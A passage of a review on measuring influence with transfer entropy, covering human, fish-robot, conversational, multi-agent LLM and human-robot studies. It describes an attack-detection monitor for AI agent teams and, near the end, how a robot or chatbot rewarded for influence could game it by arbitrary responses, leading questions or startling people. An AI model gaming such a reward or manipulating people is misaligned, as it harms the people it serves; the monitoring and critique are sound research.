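With the version of the program that preferred tagging, average transfer entropy was 0.015 bits from program to person and 0.012 bits from person to program. The program ignored the person's movements, so the second value can't reflect the person's influence on it. Estimation bias and the shared list of locations could both have contributed. The difference between the directions, about 0.003 bits, had a p-value of 0.026, but this is weak evidence because the researchers tried 59 time spacings and picked the one with the strongest effect for each version. When they simulated the two programs working together, the difference was close to zero, as expected.

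The program also headed for nearby locations, so a person who did the same would often move in the same direction without following the program. Choosing the program's destinations at random would rule out this explanation.

Robots make similar experiments possible with animals. *Bidirectional interactions facilitate the integration of a robot into a shoal* (Papaspyros, Bonnet and colleagues, 2019) describes a small robot under a ring-shaped tank that used magnets to move a lure among five zebrafish. One program always moved the lure clockwise, another always moved it towards the place with the most fish, and a third usually moved it along with its neighbours but sometimes reversed it. With the third program, information flow was similar to that in groups without a robot, and the robot led more often than with the clockwise program.

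Like the leader who never switches, the clockwise robot would have a transfer entropy of zero even if every fish followed it, so its inability to respond to the fish does not make it ideal for measuring influence. Under the third program, the robot reverses partly in response to the fish and partly by chance. An analyst could therefore compare moments when the fish were in the same arrangement but the robot acted differently. Any consistent difference in what the fish did next would be the robot's influence.

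When people interact through screens, researchers could also delay one participant's view of the other. A 0.3-second delay should increase the lag between them by about 0.3 seconds if that participant is following the other, but should leave the lag unchanged if both are responding to the same cue.

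## Measuring influence in conversation and human–robot interaction

Conversation is harder to analyse than swimming or walking because a message can take so many values. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about $10^{90}$ possible sequences of 20 tokens. Hardly any message of that length occurs twice, so counting fails, as it did with long histories. Analysts can instead convert each message into an embedding, a long list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together. But embeddings have so many dimensions that nearest-neighbour estimates shrink towards zero.

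### Sorting messages into a few groups

Transfer entropy can still be estimated by counting if most of the messages' content is discarded. *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026) sorts each speaker's messages into two to four groups by meaning. It then calculates transfer entropy with history lengths of 1, as a share of the uncertainty about the target's next message that remains once the target's last message is known.

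In 58 conversations between one of the researchers and AI assistants, influence was significant from person to assistant in 36 and from assistant to person in 25. In 2,171 conversations between pairs of people, it was significant in 784 in one direction and 620 in the other, compared with about 109 expected by chance in each direction. The test may have missed influence in the remaining conversations. In simulations, it found at most 24% of real links in the shortest records, but 84% in records with 250 exchanges.

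Hafez and colleagues also replaced the source's messages with others from the same conversation. In the dialogues they checked, this removed 87–92% of the measured influence, so most of it depended on which message the target had received. With two groups, transfer entropy can't exceed 1 bit per message, however much information the message contains.

### Semantic transfer entropy

A language model can supply probabilities for the full wording. It gives a probability for every possible next token, and multiplying these along a message gives the probability of the whole message, even one that nobody has written before. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, use this to calculate semantic transfer entropy:

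$$T_{Y \to X} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(X_t \mid X^-, Y^-, Z^-) - \log_2 p(X_t \mid X^-, Z^-)\big]$$

In the log-ratio form of conditional transfer entropy, $X_t$ is the target's next message, $X^-$ is the target's earlier messages, $Y^-$ is the source's recent messages and $Z^-$ is everyone else's. Dividing the result by the number of tokens in the target's next message gives bits per token.

Suppose a reply has four tokens. With the source's messages, the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Without those messages, the probabilities are 0.125, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.9. The log-ratios are 2, 1, 0 and 0 bits, so the reply's value is their average, 0.75 bits per token.

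Goodall and colleagues use masking to produce the forecast without the source. Language models use attention to draw on earlier tokens when they predict the next one. The mask blocks attention from the target's next message to the source's recent messages and leaves all other connections in place. Deleting the source's messages instead would also change the positions of later messages and how the model represents them.

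### Dialogues, persuasion and therapy

The researchers tested the measure on three sets of conversations using Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model. The last two reverse values in the table come from subtracting the reported difference between directions.

| Conversations | Number | Direction | Bits per token | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, mixed pairs | 2,000 | Flexible to rigid speaker | 0.51 | 0.45 |
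| Persuasion | 300 | Persuader to listener | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| High-quality therapy | 110 | Therapist to client | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Low-quality therapy | 23 | Therapist to client | 1.62 | 0.19 |

For the synthetic set, GPT-5-nano wrote 3,000 dialogues of 20 turns between speakers who began with opposing views. The prompt made each speaker either flexible or rigid, meaning slow to change their thinking when given new information. Transfer entropy averaged 0.52 bits per token from flexible speakers and 0.46 from rigid ones. Whether the listener was flexible or rigid had no clear effect, although flexible listeners should score higher if transfer entropy shows how much a listener takes in. Perhaps rigid speakers repeat themselves and so, like the leader who never switches, add little new information. The model wrote both sides of each dialogue in a single response, so there were no separate agents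 to influence each other.

In the persuasion conversations, one person asked another to donate to charity. Transfer entropy was higher from persuader to listener than in the reverse direction in 98% of them, but it did not predict whether the listener donated (p = 0.84). Persuaders may therefore have influenced what listeners wrote without affecting whether they donated.

The therapy sessions used motivational interviewing, in which the therapist tries to draw out the client's own reasons for change. Goodall and colleagues suggest that therapists in the low-quality sessions steered the conversation more. The difference between high- and low-quality sessions had a p-value of 0.024, but there were only 23 low-quality sessions and their values varied widely.

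Reply length could also explain the difference. Suppose a question gives 4 bits of information about how the answer begins and nothing about the rest. That averages 2 bits per token for a two-token answer but 0.2 for a 20-token answer. Therapists who ask many yes-or-no questions could therefore get high values because their clients give short answers. The researchers adjusted for length in the persuasion study but not in this comparison. Comparing bits per message, or only the first few tokens of each reply, would show whether length matters.

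### Testing the method

The probabilities come from the language model, which may predict a speaker badly. If $D_0$ is the average number of extra bits the model needs because its forecast without the source is wrong, and $D_1$ is the same for its forecast with the source, then

$$\text{estimate} = T_{Y \to X} + D_0 - D_1$$

Suppose a receptionist answers every caller with one of two stock sentences, chosen at random, so the true transfer entropy from caller to receptionist is zero. If the model assigns the chosen sentence a probability of 1/4 given the caller's question and 1/64 without it, the estimate is still 4 bits.

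Goodall and colleagues repeated their analyses with two other models and found the same directions, although the therapy difference narrowly missed significance with one of them (p = 0.055). This is only partly reassuring, because models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. A better control would be to train the model further on other conversations by the same speakers. If the estimate then fell sharply, much of it probably came from the model's unfamiliarity with those speakers.

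Masking may also damage the model's predictions. In a fourth experiment, the researchers compared masking with deletion while applying partial information decomposition to student essays. The estimated information that one premise gave about the claim it supported was 0.84 bits per token with deletion and 6.68 with masking. They attribute the difference to shifted token positions, and argue that semantic transfer entropy avoids the problem because both of its forecasts use the same sequence. But the masked forecasts for the essays, as they describe them, also used the same sequence. It seems more likely that the model predicts badly when it can't attend to large parts of a text.

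Language models often rely heavily on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. If the persuader speaks first, masking the persuader's messages can remove those tokens, which could exaggerate the difference between persuaders and listeners. Transfer entropy from persuader to listener fell between the start and the middle of conversations, which is consistent with this explanation, but persuaders' opening questions could have the same effect.

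Replacing the source's messages instead of masking them would help to separate these explanations. The replacements could come from another persuader at the same stage of a different conversation. Both forecasts would then use a complete text, so a higher probability with the real messages would show that their particular content mattered.

Other people's messages can carry the masked content too. Suppose Ana suggests meeting on Tuesday, Ben says "fine by me", and Carla then agrees to Tuesday. The mask stops the model from using Ana's message when it predicts Carla's, but not when it processes Ben's, so its representation of "fine by me" may still contain the day. This would make Ana's influence on Carla look too small. Repeating the calculation with Ana's message also masked when the model processes Ben's would show how much information passes through Ben's message.

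Even an accurately measured asymmetry may reflect the speakers' roles. A persuader has a goal and prepared arguments, while the listener mostly responds. To separate role from personality, the same pairs could talk twice and swap roles, with the first speaker chosen at random. If the asymmetry followed the role, it would reflect the task rather than either person's influence. The first speaker varied across the synthetic dialogues, and the difference between flexible and rigid speakers remained.

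Bai (2025), in *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, equates next-token prediction with Granger causality, which concerns prediction without intervention. Chat logs are sometimes the only evidence available. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) uses a different statistical model to study people in whom chatbots seemed to have triggered delusional episodes, and warns that dependence over time does not prove influence.

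### Teams of language-model agents

In *CASPIAN*, Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues (2026) used transfer entropy to detect attacks that spread through teams of AI agents that pass work to one another. They ran 727 scenarios, some harmless and some with attacks, in four software frameworks, which gave 2,908 records. For each pair of agents, they estimated how much the source's activity explained the target's behaviour beyond what the target's own history explained.

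Each version received a score for how well it separated attacks from harmless runs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Text similarity scored 0.748, mutual information without conditioning scored 0.797, and conditional transfer entropy scored 0.908. The final system used a faster approximation and scored 0.906, but only 0.806 when it monitored messages alone, because influence also travelled through shared memory and tools. The final system correctly identified the agent where the attack began in 73–86% of cases, depending on the framework and the set of scenarios.

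These results support using transfer entropy as an alarm, but they are weaker evidence that each link reflects real influence. The calculation doesn't condition on other agents' histories, so two agents that respond to the same instruction could appear linked. It also compares source and target activity within the same turn, so the direction of a link comes mainly from the log of who sent what to whom.

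Hafez and colleagues studied eight dialogues in which one language model questioned another. Each dialogue had only 25 turns, so they pooled the dialogues, and found significant influence in both directions. Replacing messages with ones from nearby turns removed most of this influence, which suggests that gradual drift through the task was not the main cause. But all eight dialogues used the same task.

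*Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) points out that when agents are built on the same model, one agent's output may predict another's because they share biases, even if no message has had any effect. A useful control from *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) compares the sender's real message with three alternatives: the same sender's message about a different problem, a message the receiver generates itself, and no message. If the receiver does equally well with its own message, the separate sender has added nothing useful.

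A study that aims to map influence within a team should record:

- the exact prompt each agent received at each step, including retrieved memories and tool results
- which messages each agent could see, since *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes exposure to a message from influence by it
- the order of all messages and changes to shared memory
- the model version, sampling settings and random seeds

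With this record, researchers can use the receiving agent's own model to calculate the probability of its reply with and without a message. The probabilities then come from the model that produced the reply, which removes a major weakness of semantic transfer entropy. Researchers can also replay the run with one action changed. *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does something similar by blocking one message channel and running the team again. If replies vary at random, researchers need several replays, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) warns that small numbers of trials tend to make influence look too large.

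### Transfer entropy as a reward for robots

People and robots also influence each other through movement. *Identifying Influential Actions in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) used transfer entropy to look for robot movements that affected a person's responses. The person talked to a remotely controlled robot that moved closer, moved away or turned.

Jiang, Croft and Burke (2024), in *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction*, instead made transfer entropy part of what a robot learns to maximise:

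$$\text{reward} = r + \phi\, T_{\text{other} \to \text{robot}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward for achieving the robot's goal, and $\phi$ sets the weight of transfer entropy. The formula rewards the robot for letting the other agent's past actions influence its own next action. A clear response is meant to make the robot's intentions easier to read.

They tested this in a game where two players approach each other along a corridor. Each player has a private goal, either to meet the other or to pass. Players with the same goal can both succeed, while players with different goals compete. The table shows average results from simulations, with "responsive" for agents that earned a reward for transfer entropy and "resistant" for agents that paid a penalty for it:

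| Pair | Success with the same goal | Wins with different goals |
|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary agents | 63.5% | 48.3% and 51.7% |
| Ordinary and responsive | 77.0% | 63.4% and 36.6% |
| Two responsive agents | 91.7% | 50.0% and 50.1% |
| Ordinary and resistant | 51.4% | 51.0% and 49.0% |
| Two resistant agents | 49.7% | 49.8% and 50.2% |

Random play succeeds 50% of the time, so resistance removed almost all the benefit of having a shared goal.

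Twenty-six people played 100 rounds on a screen with each type of agent. They did best with the responsive agent, whether its goals matched theirs or conflicted with them. Their survey answers showed no significant differences between the agents, so people may have benefited without noticing why.

With a physical robot, the results were mixed. Ten people walked towards it 80 times under each of two policies, responsive and resistant. They again cooperated better with the responsive robot, but they won more often against the resistant one when their goals conflicted. Jiang and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including fatigue and the small number of participants. Some people may also have thought they had met the robot when they were still too far away for the system to count it.

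### When influence becomes the goal

Rewarding transfer entropy had one drawback in the simulations. The responsive agent won only 36.6% of its contests with an ordinary agent, because being easy to read also helped its opponent. Jiang and colleagues consider this desirable when a robot should give way to people, but it would be a poor design for a robot that must guard something against an intruder.

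A robot can also earn the reward without communicating anything useful. Suppose a person moves left, straight or right equally often, and the robot picks its next move by applying an arbitrary rule to the person's last move. If each of the person's moves leads to a different robot move, the transfer entropy is $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits, the maximum for three moves. A robot that always goes straight earns nothing, although its behaviour is the easiest to predict.

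Rewarding influence in the other direction, from robot to person, would be riskier because the robot could earn the reward by blocking people's way or startling them. A chatbot rewarded for semantic transfer entropy could learn to ask leading questions with short, predictable answers. In the therapy sessions, higher values from therapist to client were associated with lower quality, and in the persuasion conversations, higher values were not associated with more donations. Developers who use such a reward should therefore measure separately whether people achieve their own goals, as Jiang and colleagues did.
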